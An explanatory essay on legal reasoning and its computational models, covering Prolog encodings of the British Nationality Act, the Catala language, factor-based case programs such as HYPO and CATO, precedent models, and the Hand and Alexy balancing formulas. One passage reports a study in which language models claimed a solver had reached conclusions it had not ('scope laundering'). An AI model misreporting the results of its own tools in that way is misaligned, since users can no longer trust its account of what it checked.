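| Disability permit? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can exceed 8 mph? | Not needed | No | Yes |
| Exempt? | No | Yes | No |
| Result | May not enter | May enter | May not enter |

An attendant can check the permit and the top speed, but the user of the code must decide whether something is a "vehicle", which was Hart's original question. The answer does not matter for the slow scooter, which is allowed in with its permit either way. For the fast scooter, a user who thinks that a mobility scooter is a vehicle will get the opposite result from one who thinks it is not.

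The programmer could add a clause that defines a vehicle as anything with wheels that carries people or goods, but that would ban prams. Exempting prams would then require a definition of a pram. A few American judges have consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of disputed words, but the three clauses would work equally well with any answer.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

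Sergot, Sadri and colleagues at Imperial College London applied this technique to a real statute in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). They chose the British Nationality Act 1981 because it consists largely of definitions and because no court decisions had yet complicated it when they began. They used Prolog, a programming language in which a typical statement has the form "A if B and C".

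Under the act's opening provision, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a citizen or settled in the country. In one test, a user asked whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program worked backwards from the conclusion that he was a citizen to the conditions for it, and asked the user for missing facts, such as the identity and status of Peter's father. The user could type "why" to see the reason for a question, or "how" to see the rules behind an answer, so the program set out its steps more completely than most judicial opinions do.

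The act also uses vague phrases, such as "good character", without defining them. The group assumed that a vague condition holds and attached it to the answer, so the program reports that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". They treated official discretion similarly. Where the Secretary of State may treat a period of twelve months as six years, they wrote one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the Secretary decides it should.

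Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete act came to about 500 rules. Their demonstration ran about 150 of these on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

Translating the act required some decisions about what it meant. A newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A program that treats whatever it cannot prove as false would find no record of qualifying parents, conclude that the parents did not qualify, and deny citizenship to the children the provision protects. The group rewrote the conditions so that the child is a citizen if either parent remains unknown. They also had to decide when such a child becomes a citizen, and another coder might have decided differently. The wording suggested the day of birth,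 but they chose the day of discovery because nobody would know exactly when the child was born.

Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity in the act than they had expected, and they could usually identify the intended reading without much trouble. However, the act was a favourable test because lawyers had not yet argued over its wording. The group aimed to apply rules mechanically to individual cases and did not claim to have simulated legal reasoning.

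### Exceptions and the Catala language

Under the foundling provision, the program must withdraw its earlier conclusion if the child's parents later turn up and neither was a citizen or settled in the country. In ordinary deductive logic, a new fact never cancels a valid conclusion. Default logic allows such withdrawals because it lets a conclusion stand only until an exception defeats it. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) point out in *CUTECat* that laws prescribing calculations commonly have this structure, with a base case in one place and exceptions scattered through the text, and that most programming languages express it awkwardly.

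Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed a language around default logic for tax and benefits law. A programmer can write each exception beside the paragraph of law that creates it, so that a lawyer can compare the code with the text. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe how Catala combines a general rule with its exceptions:

- If exactly one exception applies, its result stands.
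- If two or more exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict.
- If no exception applies and the condition of the general rule is met, the general result stands.
- If no exception applies and that condition is not met, the program returns an empty result.

If a programmer enters the permit and the speed limit from the park rule as two separate exceptions, the fast scooter triggers both and the program reports a conflict. To get an answer, the programmer has to make the speed limit an exception to the permit, and the town's wording may not settle which should prevail. A park bench is not a vehicle and triggers neither exception, so the program returns an empty result, whereas the earlier program would have let the bench in. Heydari and Leowald interpret a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a gap. This suits a careful formalist, because the program gives no answer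 where the rules don't determine one.

Merigoux and colleagues coded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depends on the number of dependent children and, since a 2015 reform, on the family's income. Their results matched the government's public simulator in the cases they compared, but they found a discrepancy with OpenFisca, another program that calculates the same benefits. Heydari and Leowald also credit Catala with exposing a bug in the production software of the French family benefits agency, presumably in other work, since the comparison with the public simulator turned up no problem. Such comparisons are good at catching errors in arithmetic and in rarely used exceptions, but two programs may agree only because they contain the same misreading of the law.

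### From text to logic to solver

Coding a statute by hand takes a long time, and the code needs revising whenever the law changes. Researchers have therefore tried having language models do the translation, which is known as autoformalization. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, a study from June 2026, tested this on confidentiality agreements. Given a passage from a contract and a proposed conclusion, their system worked as follows:

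1. The language model selects the clauses that bear on the conclusion.
2. It gives a single name to expressions that mean the same thing, so that the logic does not treat them as unrelated.
3. It translates the clauses and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with exact equivalents of words such as "all", "some" and "not". It also writes out any background assumptions as separate statements.
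4. It turns the logic into code for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together.

A contract passage P entails a conclusion H if P cannot be true while H is false (P ∧ ¬H is impossible). It contradicts H if the two cannot both be true (P ∧ H is impossible). If both combinations are possible, the result is "neutral", meaning the passage leaves open whether H is true.

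One contract let the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Wang and colleagues class the claim that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement as neutral, because someone might have disclosed the information for a purpose the agreement never mentions. The claim follows if the model assumes that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, which many readers would assume without noticing.

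### Five models and a solver

The researchers started from ContractNLI, a public dataset built from 607 real agreements. Its labels reflect how people would ordinarily interpret the contracts. The researchers relabelled 400 examples by the strict logical test, then added variants that supplied the missing assumption, bringing the total to 610. The relabelling moved 71 examples from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, but only 18 out of neutral. Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion was entailed or neutral.

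Five language models then classified the examples under three conditions. In the first, they answered directly. In the second, they translated the text into logic and were told to run the solver, but gave the classification themselves. In the third, the researchers ran the models' code through Z3 and used its output as the classification. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48 per cent.

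| Model | Direct answer | Model's verdict from the logic | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Translation into logic helped three of the five models, and it helped Claude by far the most. The solver's low scores are partly due to broken code. After three rounds of repair, 28.7 per cent of Llama's outputs and 23.6 per cent of DeepSeek's were still unusable, compared with none of Claude's.

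The models and the solver tended to make opposite mistakes. When the models answered directly, they mislabelled neutral cases as entailment in 12 to 30 per cent of all examples, because they added assumptions that were not in the text. With the solver, this fell to between 1 and 13 per cent. The solver more often returned "neutral" when the right answer was entailment. This happened in 5 to 27 per cent of examples, because the logic lacked a step that the conclusion needed.

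A model's own verdict was also poor evidence of what its logic implied. All five models sometimes gave entailment or contradiction as the solver's result when the solver, once run, returned neutral. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6 per cent when invalid outputs are excluded. Claude's 83 per cent therefore does not show that its answers followed from the logic. It may have corrected faulty translations by using the ordinary sense of the words. A lawyer might welcome that, but could not rely on the formal proof as the reason for the answer.

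Using a solver does not rule out unstated assumptions either. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added a rule that some obligations survive the end of the contract, and the solver then reasoned correctly from a premise that the clause did not contain.

The strict labels also count as errors some of the models' entailments that the original annotators had accepted as sound readings of the contract. Schauer's formalism is less strict than first-order logic here, because he counts lawyers' shared conventions as part of a text's literal meaning. Newer models may translate better than these five, but better translation will not settle which assumptions the law permits, and Wang and colleagues suggest leaving that to lawyers. When the solver returns "neutral", it could identify the smallest set of assumptions that would change the result, and a lawyer could accept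 or reject them.

### Training on verified law

In an April 2026 paper, Heydari and Leowald propose using this kind of checking to train legal AI. They borrow the approach from mathematics, where AI systems have improved by writing proofs that a separate program accepts or rejects. In their design, a language model translates a legal text into an extended version of Catala that can also express obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A small checking program then looks for errors and tests general constraints. For example, to confirm that a tax is never negative, it uses Z3 to search for an input that would make the tax negative. If no such input exists, the constraint holds in every case.

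The code must also give the right results on worked examples from legal commentaries. A translation that passes every check gets full marks, a well-formed one that fails a test gets partial credit, and a malformed one gets nothing. The model produces several translations of each text, and training makes translations like those that scored above the group's average more likely.

Heydari and Leowald promise correct results only for what they call "bound determinations", such as deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules, where no competing interpretation is available. For example, under German law, a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January 2026 would end on 31 February. Because that date does not exist, the period ends on 28 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. A program can guarantee such an answer if someone has coded the rules correctly.

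They offer a weaker guarantee for open-textured questions. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and courts apply a five-factor test to decide whether an activity affects that commerce enough. The checker can confirm that an analysis addresses all five factors in the right order. The language model still has to decide whether an activity is "economic in nature", which is one of the factors. Heydari and Leowald expect this open part of the law to shrink as courts decide more cases.

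Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their design with existing legal AI. They cite a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala for French tax law 88.8 per cent of the time, but syntactically valid code can still state the wrong rule. They acknowledge that their checker would verify a wrong conclusion if the code contained the wrong law. A translation with an invented rule, like the survival rule that Wang and colleagues found, could also earn full marks in training if it was well formed and passed worked examples that did not involve that rule. Heydari and Leowald would also translate the code back into prose, compare it with the statute and send difficult cases to legal experts, but someone would still have to judge whether the prose and the statute mean the same thing.

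## The case for analogy, and how precedents are encoded

The nationality program and Catala both need a written rule to translate into code. Much of the common law consists of earlier decisions instead, each made on different facts. Defenders of analogy argue that judges can reason from those decisions to a sound answer without first agreeing on a general theory. Since the 1980s, programmers have tried to reproduce this reasoning in software.

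### From one case to the next

The legal scholar Edward Levi gave the best-known American account of legal analogy in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). In a passage that Huhn quotes, Levi calls legal reasoning "reasoning by example" and divides it into three steps: the judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule of law inherent in the first, and applies that rule to the second. The court in the California surrogacy case took the second step when it inferred a rule from the law on artificial insemination, namely that someone who causes a birth by consenting to a medical procedure is the child's legal parent.

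In Levi's account, a judge first notices that the new case resembles an earlier one and then words the rule with both cases in view, whereas a formalist begins with the rule. Common law rules therefore change as judges apply them. This lets the law adapt to surrogacy or cable television, but if judges can reword the rule each time, it is unclear how the earlier case limits them.

In 1996 Scott Brewer, a Harvard law professor, tried to explain how reasoning by analogy works. He divided writers on the subject into "mystics", who trust analogy without explaining what makes a similarity relevant, and "skeptics", who have less confidence in it. In Brewer's account, a judge starts from the earlier case and proposes a rule that would explain why the two cases should be treated alike. The judge tests the rule against other decided cases and the reasons that might justify it, revises it if necessary,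 and then applies it by deduction. Suppose a court has let a wheelchair into the park. A judge might propose that anything carrying a disabled person may enter, then remember a decision that kept out a disabled driver's car, and narrow the rule to devices designed for use among pedestrians.

The testing step gives judges a chance to catch a bad analogy. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation, reasoning that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover it. Huhn reports that the law professor Cass Sunstein uses the opinion as an example of formalist analogy done badly. In both cases the state forces a medical procedure on someone for the public's benefit, but only sterilisation takes away the person's ability to have children. If Holmes had tested his principle on forced organ donation, he might have noticed how much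 it would permit.

### What judges gain from analogy

Sunstein nevertheless defended the method in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), arguing that people can often agree on the outcome of a case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. One judge may think that free speech matters because it serves democracy, and another because it respects individuals. Both may accept that a town cannot ban a peaceful march because it dislikes the marchers, and they can reason from that shared judgment to a case about leaflets. This is useful on a court with several members, who have little time for philosophy but must reach a decision.

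Sunstein also thought that analogy made the law more stable and predictable. But he conceded that it produces "principled consistency, at best, and not truth at all", since a judge who follows a mistaken decision repeats the mistake. Judges also cannot always avoid theory. Thomas and Kennedy could not have settled their disagreement in *Denver Area* without deciding whose freedom the First Amendment chiefly protects. Sunstein's defence is strongest when one earlier case is clearly the closest match.

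Emily Sherwin made a more modest argument in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law* (1999). She called the practice "unscientific" and defended it for the indirect benefits of requiring judges to explain new decisions by their relation to old ones. In the passage that Huhn quotes, she lists four:

- Judges who study many earlier decisions have more information to work with.
- The rules that emerge combine the efforts of many judges over time.
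- The practice corrects a bias that might lead judges to underrate how much people rely on past decisions.
- Slow change limits the damage from any one error and helps the public accept the law.

Slow change can also preserve an injustice. Todd Brower argued in 1997 that reasoning by analogy had failed gay and lesbian litigants. This can happen when a court compares an unfamiliar relationship with those the law already recognises, so that earlier exclusions become the reason for the next one. Sherwin's defence allows for such failures, because it concerns how judges perform over many cases and does not assume that the closest precedent gives the right answer in each. A program for finding similar cases would therefore provide only some of the benefits she describes. It could search more decisions than any judge could read, but would do little to correct a judge's bias if the judge only glanced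 at the result.

### HYPO and CATO

HYPO, a program by Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, had been generating arguments from precedent for more than a decade when Sunstein denied in 2001 that computers could reason by analogy. It deals with trade secret disputes, in which a business accuses another business or a former employee of misusing confidential information. HYPO describes each case by "dimensions", features that can favour a side more or less strongly, such as the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff has disclosed the secret. *AA-RM Wrestling* (Rigoni 2021) gives a simpler example from road accidents. The driver's speed favours the injured plaintiff if it is above the limit, more strongly the higher it is, and otherwise favours the driver.

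Vincent Aleven built HYPO's successor, CATO, in the 1990s to teach law students how to argue from cases. It uses factors, which are labelled fact patterns that favour one side and are either present or absent. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, list all 26 of them, 13 for each side. They include:

| Factor | Meaning | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| F6 | The plaintiff took concrete security measures | Plaintiff |
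| F7 | The plaintiff's former employee brought development materials along | Plaintiff |
| F10 | The plaintiff disclosed product information to outsiders | Defendant |
| F16 | Someone could learn the information by reverse engineering, such as taking the product apart | Defendant |
| F19 | The plaintiff took no security measures | Defendant |
| F21 | The defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff |
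| F25 | The defendant actually reverse-engineered the information | Defendant |

Once each case is a list of factors, a program can compare cases by comparing lists. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) represents a real precedent, the *Yokana* case, as F7, F10 and F16, with a loss for the plaintiff. Suppose that in a new dispute an engineer has left a company with its drawings (F7), knowing that they were confidential (F21), although a competitor could have learned the design by reverse engineering (F16). Blass and Forbus (2023), in *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning*, summarise how programs of HYPO's type would argue the case:

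1. **Cite a case.** The program finds the decided case that shares the most factors with the new one and proposes the same outcome. If that is *Yokana*, which shares F7 and F16, it proposes that the engineer should win.
2. **Answer it.** The program then argues against its own proposal. It can distinguish *Yokana*, because the plaintiff there had disclosed information to outsiders, and because F21 appears only in the new case. It can also offer a counterexample. Suppose it finds a case with F6, F16 and F21 that the plaintiff won.
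3. **Rebut.** The program returns to the engineer's side and distinguishes the counterexample, because the plaintiff in that case had taken security measures and the new case includes none.

This would help a student or a lawyer preparing for a hearing anticipate the other side's arguments. It does not determine how much weight F21 should have relative to F16.

CATO also has a hierarchy that connects factors to the broader legal issues that make them matter. For example, F10 and F19 both bear on whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. Suppose a plaintiff disclosed its design to outsiders, and the defendant cites a precedent in which the plaintiff lost because it had no security. The current plaintiff can distinguish the precedent by pointing out that it had locks and passwords. CATO can use the hierarchy to generate the defendant's reply that the difference is superficial,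 since both companies failed to guard their secrets. This partly answers Burton's problem of importance, because the program has a stored reason for treating two different facts as alike, though people had to supply that reason in advance. Later programs also record the values that factors serve, and *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tests how well language models reason with such a hierarchy.

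### How a precedent binds

HYPO and CATO help people argue from cases, but lawyers also say that some precedents bind a court, whatever the judge prefers. Levi's account raises the question of how earlier decisions can restrict later courts while leaving them some freedom, which the philosopher Horty (2011) tried to answer in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*. In his "reason model", a later court must respect how earlier courts ranked the reasons on each side.

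*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a precedent in this model as a fact situation, an outcome and a reason. The fact situation is the set of all factors present in the case, and the outcome is the side that won. The reason is a set of factors supporting the winning side that the judge considered sufficient for that outcome despite the factors supporting the other side.

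Let X be the reason and Y the set of all the losing side's factors in the case. The decision establishes that X outweighs Y, written X > Y. It follows that any set containing X outweighs Y or any part of Y. A later court must not reverse any of these rankings.

The park gives a simple example. Suppose riders whom the town has turned away can sue for admission, so the rider is the plaintiff and the town is the defendant. There are two factors on each side:

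- p1: the rider cannot walk far
- p2: the device moves at walking pace
- d1: the device has a motor
- d2: the device is noisy

The first rider has a slow, quiet electric wheelchair, so the factors are p1, p2 and d1. The court rules for the rider and gives p1 as its reason. The precedent therefore establishes {p1} > {d1}.

The second rider has a fast, quiet mobility scooter, so the only factors are p1 and d1. To rule for the town, the court would have to hold that the motor outweighs the rider's difficulty in walking. The first decision established the opposite, so the rider must win.

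A third rider arrives on a scooter that is fast and noisy. The factors are now p1, d1 and d2. No court has yet compared p1 with d1 and d2 together, so this court may rule either way. If it rules for the town because of the motor and the noise, it establishes {d1, d2} > {p1}, which is compatible with the first decision. If it rules for the rider because of p1, it establishes {p1} > {d1, d2}, and later courts must admit other disabled riders on noisy scooters unless the town has some further factor in its favour. However, the court could not rule for the town because of the motor alone, since this would again rank d1 above p1.

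### Reasons or results

The rival "result model" ignores the reason the court gave. According to *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a precedent controls a new case in this model only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it has all the factors that supported the earlier outcome and no additional factors against it. This is equivalent to counting every factor on the winning side as part of the reason, so the wheelchair decision establishes only {p1, p2} > {d1}. The fast, quiet scooter lacks p2, so the court may keep it out.

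| New case | Factors | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another slow, quiet wheelchair | p1, p2, d1 | Rider must win | Rider must win |
| Fast, quiet mobility scooter | p1, d1 | Rider must win | Either may win |
| Fast, noisy mobility scooter | p1, d1, d2 | Either may win | Either may win |
| Slow, quiet electric cart whose rider walks easily | p2, d1 | Either may win | Either may win |

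The reason model gives precedents more force, but it relies on what the first judge wrote. That judge had a slow wheelchair in mind and may never have considered whether difficulty in walking would also justify admitting a fast scooter. Judges also reinterpret one another. Blass and Forbus describe how one judge may declare that three factors lead to an outcome, and a later judge may say that the first misunderstood the rule and that two are enough. In some cases, such as *Denver Area*, the judges in the majority share no single reason, so a programmer would have to choose whose reason to encode. The result model avoids these problems, but its precedents bind less often, because a new case may lack one of the many factors that helped the earlier winner.

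Rigoni, who helped develop the reason model, uses a contract example to show how constraints accumulate. A court enforces an oral agreement to supply fifty widgets for $50. If nothing favoured the supplier, the decision has almost no effect on later cases. If the court enforces the agreement even though making the widgets would now cost the supplier $10,000, it establishes that the agreement outweighs that hardship. A later court can still refuse to enforce a similar agreement if widgets have since become illegal, because the earlier court did not consider that reason. As courts decide more cases, new combinations of reasons become rarer and judges have less freedom.

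In the reason model, a court that distinguishes a precedent leaves the earlier rule unchanged and adds a second rule that takes priority in certain circumstances. In the widget example, the first rule enforces oral agreements, and the second releases a supplier who faces both undue hardship and a ban on the goods. Overruling, by contrast, replaces the earlier rule. Lawyers often think of distinguishing as refining the earlier rule, but Rigoni objects that a trial court could then rewrite a Supreme Court rule and so bind the appeal courts above it.

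Both models have difficulty when precedents conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and another loses, even though the second case has more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant. The two precedents may then require opposite outcomes in a third dispute. The facts alone cannot settle that dispute, so a court would also have to consider which decision came later and which court made each one.

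### Matching without factors

A factor-based program can compare only the facts someone has labelled. Blass and Forbus tried to do without a prepared list of factors by using the Structure Mapping Engine, a program that models how people draw analogies. The program matches the people, objects and events in two stories by the relations between them. Suppose Ann walked across Bill's lawn without permission and a court found that she had trespassed. In a new case, Carl drives across Dana's field without permission. The program can match Ann with Carl, Bill with Dana and the lawn with the field. It then carries over the court's finding, which the second story lacks, and infers that Carl trespassed.

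They tested several methods on 100 Illinois cases of assault, battery and trespass. The court had found someone liable in 71 of them. The programs worked from simplified English accounts that other software had translated into logic. In the most direct method, the program retrieved similar material from the other cases and copied the outcome of the best match. In another, it merged similar liability cases, kept only the facts that most of them shared, and turned the result into an if-then rule, which it then applied without further analogy. They also tested two language models, GPT-J and legalBERT, which are far weaker than current ones.

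| Method | Correct first answers |
|---|---|
| Rules learned from merged cases | 47% |
| legalBERT, choosing among four answers | 33% |
| Direct analogy | 17% |
| GPT-J | 12% |

The score for direct analogy rises to 28 per cent if answers that identify the right wrongdoer but get one other detail wrong, such as the act or the victim, also count as correct. The score for learned rules is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers counted a case without liability as correct whenever the program failed to derive liability. A program with no rules would therefore have scored 29 per cent. The learned rules were correct in 24 of the 29 cases without liability but in only 23 of the 71 with it. Direct analogy still did worse on those 71, with 14 correct.

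The program often failed because it started from the wrong comparison. When the researchers let the direct method check its answer against the real outcome and try again, up to six times, it solved 46 of the 100 cases by the strict standard. An undecided case has no outcome to check against, so a practical system would need a better way to choose the precedent. The results give some support to Brewer's view that a judge should first extract a rule from the cases and then apply it, but the systems' scores were too low to settle how lawyers ought to reason.

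Similarity can also mislead, because some differences strengthen a case. Rigoni makes this point while discussing an analogical theory by Katharina Stevens. Suppose a court lets a minor cancel a contract even though he looked like an adult and the other party never asked his age. If the next minor looks young, the second case is less similar to the first, but the minor has a better claim because a fact that favoured the other party is absent. A program that uses factors can handle this easily, since each factor favours a particular side. Stevens's solution is to let a court distinguish a precedent only by a difference that counts against the earlier outcome.

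### Who assigns the factors

Someone has to choose the list of factors and decide which are present in each case. Legal experts drew up CATO's list from reported cases. These choices determine much of what a program can later conclude. In the park example, the court in the third case was free only because the list included noise. Rigoni warns that coding cases by hand gives a modeller a chance to "rig the game". A coder who knows that the plaintiff won may record that the defendant knew the information was confidential, even if the evidence was thin.

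Language models could take over at least the second task. In an October 2026 study, Zhang and Ashley used one language model to write passages of two to four sentences, each illustrating a CATO factor. A second model labelled every passage against all 26 factor definitions, and a third settled disagreements. One passage illustrates factor F19 with a company that keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Human labels, assigned without seeing the models' labels, matched them on 217 of 220 passages (98.6 per cent).

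That figure probably overstates how well models would identify factors in real cases. The researchers kept a passage only if the labelling confirmed the factor it was meant to illustrate, which removed many of the doubtful passages. Each passage also concerned a single factor and any others that followed from it. A judicial opinion is much longer, usually involves several factors, and may describe disputed facts.

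Zhang and Ashley mainly tested whether three small models, with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, represent the factors internally. They recorded the numbers each model computed while processing a passage and trained a simple classifier to detect each factor from those numbers. They scored each classifier on how reliably it ranked passages with the factor above passages without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. They then used a sparse autoencoder to separate the numbers into thousands of features. The best single feature for each factor scored between 0.86 and 1.00.

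A classifier that used only words and pairs of words also scored almost perfectly, so the experiment does not show that the models represent the legal idea separately from the phrases that usually express it. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best indicator of both F16 (whether someone could reverse-engineer the information) and F25 (whether the defendant actually did). The difference matters in court, because an engineer who took the drawings may be able to argue the first but not the second. The model may still distinguish the two factors, since the classifier that used all the numbers detected both almost perfectly.

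The researchers suggest a harder test, where the wording stays similar but the legal facts change. For example, a passage might describe strict security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff. They also plan to try their method on full judicial opinions. Even if it does well there, predicting a decision would still be difficult, because judges write their opinions after deciding who should win and may describe the facts in a way that supports the outcome. A lawyer preparing for trial has only the evidence, and has to work out which factors the judge will find in it.

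## The case for realism, and how policies are weighed by machine

Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that the purpose of studying law is to predict what judges will do. He asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would. Such a man cares nothing for morality but wants to keep his money and stay out of prison, so he wants to know how the courts are likely to act. To him, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he breaks it. Similarly, a lawyer retelling a client's story leaves out that the client wore a white hat, because the hat won't change the court's decision.

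Judges cannot decide cases by predicting their own decisions. Holmes thought they had a duty to weigh "considerations of social advantage", which is the core of realism in Huhn's sense. Later writers tried to turn this weighing into formulas and programs, while other researchers built programs that predict what courts will do, which is what Holmes's bad man wants to know.

### Holmes, Cardozo and Posner

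"You can give any conclusion a logical form," Holmes said. A judge who reads an unwritten condition into a contract does so because of some belief about how people do business, or about good policy, though the opinion may look like a deduction.

Holmes also thought that rules go wrong when judges follow tradition without asking what a rule is for. His example was theft. An owner suffers the same loss whether a thief takes his property or keeps something the owner had entrusted to him. But early law was mainly concerned with preventing violence, so larceny required a wrongful taking. Legislatures later made embezzlement a separate crime, and in some places a thief charged with larceny could still argue that he should have been charged with embezzlement, or the reverse.

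Reading a law by its purpose was already an old idea. In *Heydon's Case* (1584), the court told English judges to ask what defect in the earlier law a statute was meant to cure, and to read the statute so as to "suppress the mischief, and advance the remedy".

Benjamin Cardozo, a New York judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, wrote the best-known statement of the method in *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921): "The final cause of law is the welfare of society." He meant that judges should consult social welfare when deciding how far an existing rule extends, not that they may set rules aside whenever they think of better ones. He counted certainty and uniformity as part of that welfare. A realist who follows Cardozo can therefore enforce a strict filing deadline because people benefit from knowing when it falls.

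Richard Posner brought economics to the method. In *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker* (2009), he described a contract as an option to perform or pay. Suppose a factory has promised a machine to one buyer, and another offers much more for it. If the factory sells to the second buyer and fully compensates the first, the first buyer is no worse off, and the factory and the second buyer both gain. Economists call this an efficient breach, and Posner concluded that the factory has done nothing wrong.

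### Five skills of policy analysis

Huhn breaks policy analysis into five skills. One of Holmes's examples shows how they fit together. The law protects a former employer who honestly gives false information about a servant. A judge deciding whether to create that protection would need to:

1. **Predict the consequences.** If employers had to pay for honest mistakes, many might refuse to give references.
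2. **Identify the interests.** New employers need information, and servants need their good names.
3. **Weigh each interest.** The judge has to decide how much frank references matter compared with a servant's reputation.
4. **Estimate the chance of success.** The protection achieves little if employers stay silent anyway.
5. **Balance the interests.** The judge considers all the weights and likelihoods together.

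Evidence can help with the first and fourth steps. Cardozo describes how New York's courts struck down a law against night work for women in 1907 as arbitrary, then upheld a similar law in 1915, when they knew more about social workers' findings. Evidence helps much less with the third step. A court today would also ask whether such a law discriminates against women, and investigating working conditions cannot settle how much weight to give that discrimination.

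### Can balancing serve any ideology?

Huhn concedes that a judge can use realism "in service of any ideology". He quotes a 1992 article in which Posner listed rival theories of the US Constitution. One would repeal the New Deal economic reforms of the 1930s, and another would make the Constitution a charter of socialism. Posner thought an approach that allowed so much choice would make constitutional law unstable.

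Holmes answered that judges who refuse to weigh policies still weigh them, without saying so and often without noticing. He suspected that fear of socialism had influenced judges who would never have given it as a reason. *Lochner v. New York*, a case about bakers' hours decided eight years later, fits this suspicion. Holmes objected in dissent that a constitution "is not intended to embody a particular economic theory". If a judge openly ranks freedom of contract above bakers' health, critics can challenge the ranking. Holmes also thought that judges would sometimes feel less sure of such choices if they had to state them.

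He did not always take his own advice. In *Buck v. Bell*, the sterilisation case, he hardly weighed what the woman would lose.

A judge's choice is easier to criticise when the balancing is done openly, but openness does not explain why the judge's ranking of values should prevail over anyone else's. The published reasons may also differ from the ones that moved the judge. Cardozo's main safeguard was to confine weighing to the gaps that existing law leaves. That limits judges' power only if they agree on where the gaps are, and Breyer and Kennedy disagreed about that in *Denver Area*.

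### The Hand formula

Two well-known formulas express the weighing as arithmetic. The first comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that no general rule could determine when an owner is liable for leaving a barge unattended. Liability depends on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner is negligent if B < PL, meaning that the precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent.

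Suppose an attendant costs $500 and a runaway barge would do $40,000 of damage.

| Probability of an accident | Expected loss (PL) | Burden (B) | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 | $500 | No |
| 2% | $800 | $500 | Yes |

The result changes at a risk of 1.25 per cent. Few barge owners have records good enough to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk, so the outcome may depend on which expert the court believes.

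The other inputs are no easier to estimate. If the accident could kill someone, the court has to put a price on a life. The simple version also assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If an attendant would reduce it only from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected saving is $400 and the owner is not negligent after all. Hand gave no figures when he concluded that the company should have kept an attendant aboard during daylight working hours.

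### Alexy's weight formula

The second formula is meant for conflicts between principles, such as free speech and the protection of children, which have no price in dollars. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy wanted to show that balancing has as clear a structure as a syllogism. Applying a rule follows the laws of logic, Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), argues, while balancing follows the laws of arithmetic. The formula compares two principles:

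(I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I is the intensity with which a decision would affect the principle. W is the principle's abstract weight, meaning its importance apart from the case, and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. Intensity and abstract weight are usually scored 1, 2 or 4, for light, moderate or serious. Reliability is scored 1, 1/2 or 1/4. If the ratio is above 1, the first principle prevails.

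A judge could apply this to section 10(a), the provision in *Denver Area* that let cable operators refuse indecent programmes. These scores are invented:

| | Intensity | Abstract weight | Reliability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting children | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Free speech | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 4 |

The ratio is 2, so the judge upholds the section. The free speech side has a reliability of only 1/2 because operators might not drop the programmes. If the evidence that these programmes harm children turned out to be weaker and the judge halved its reliability, both products would be 4 and the principles would tie. If it also became certain that operators would drop the programmes, the ratio would fall to 1/2 and the judge would strike the section down.

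The choice of scale can also change the outcome. Suppose a decision seriously affects a principle of light weight and moderately affects one of moderate weight, with full reliability on both sides. On the scale of 1, 2 and 4, both products are 4. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the first product is 3 and the second is still 4, so the second principle outweighs the first.

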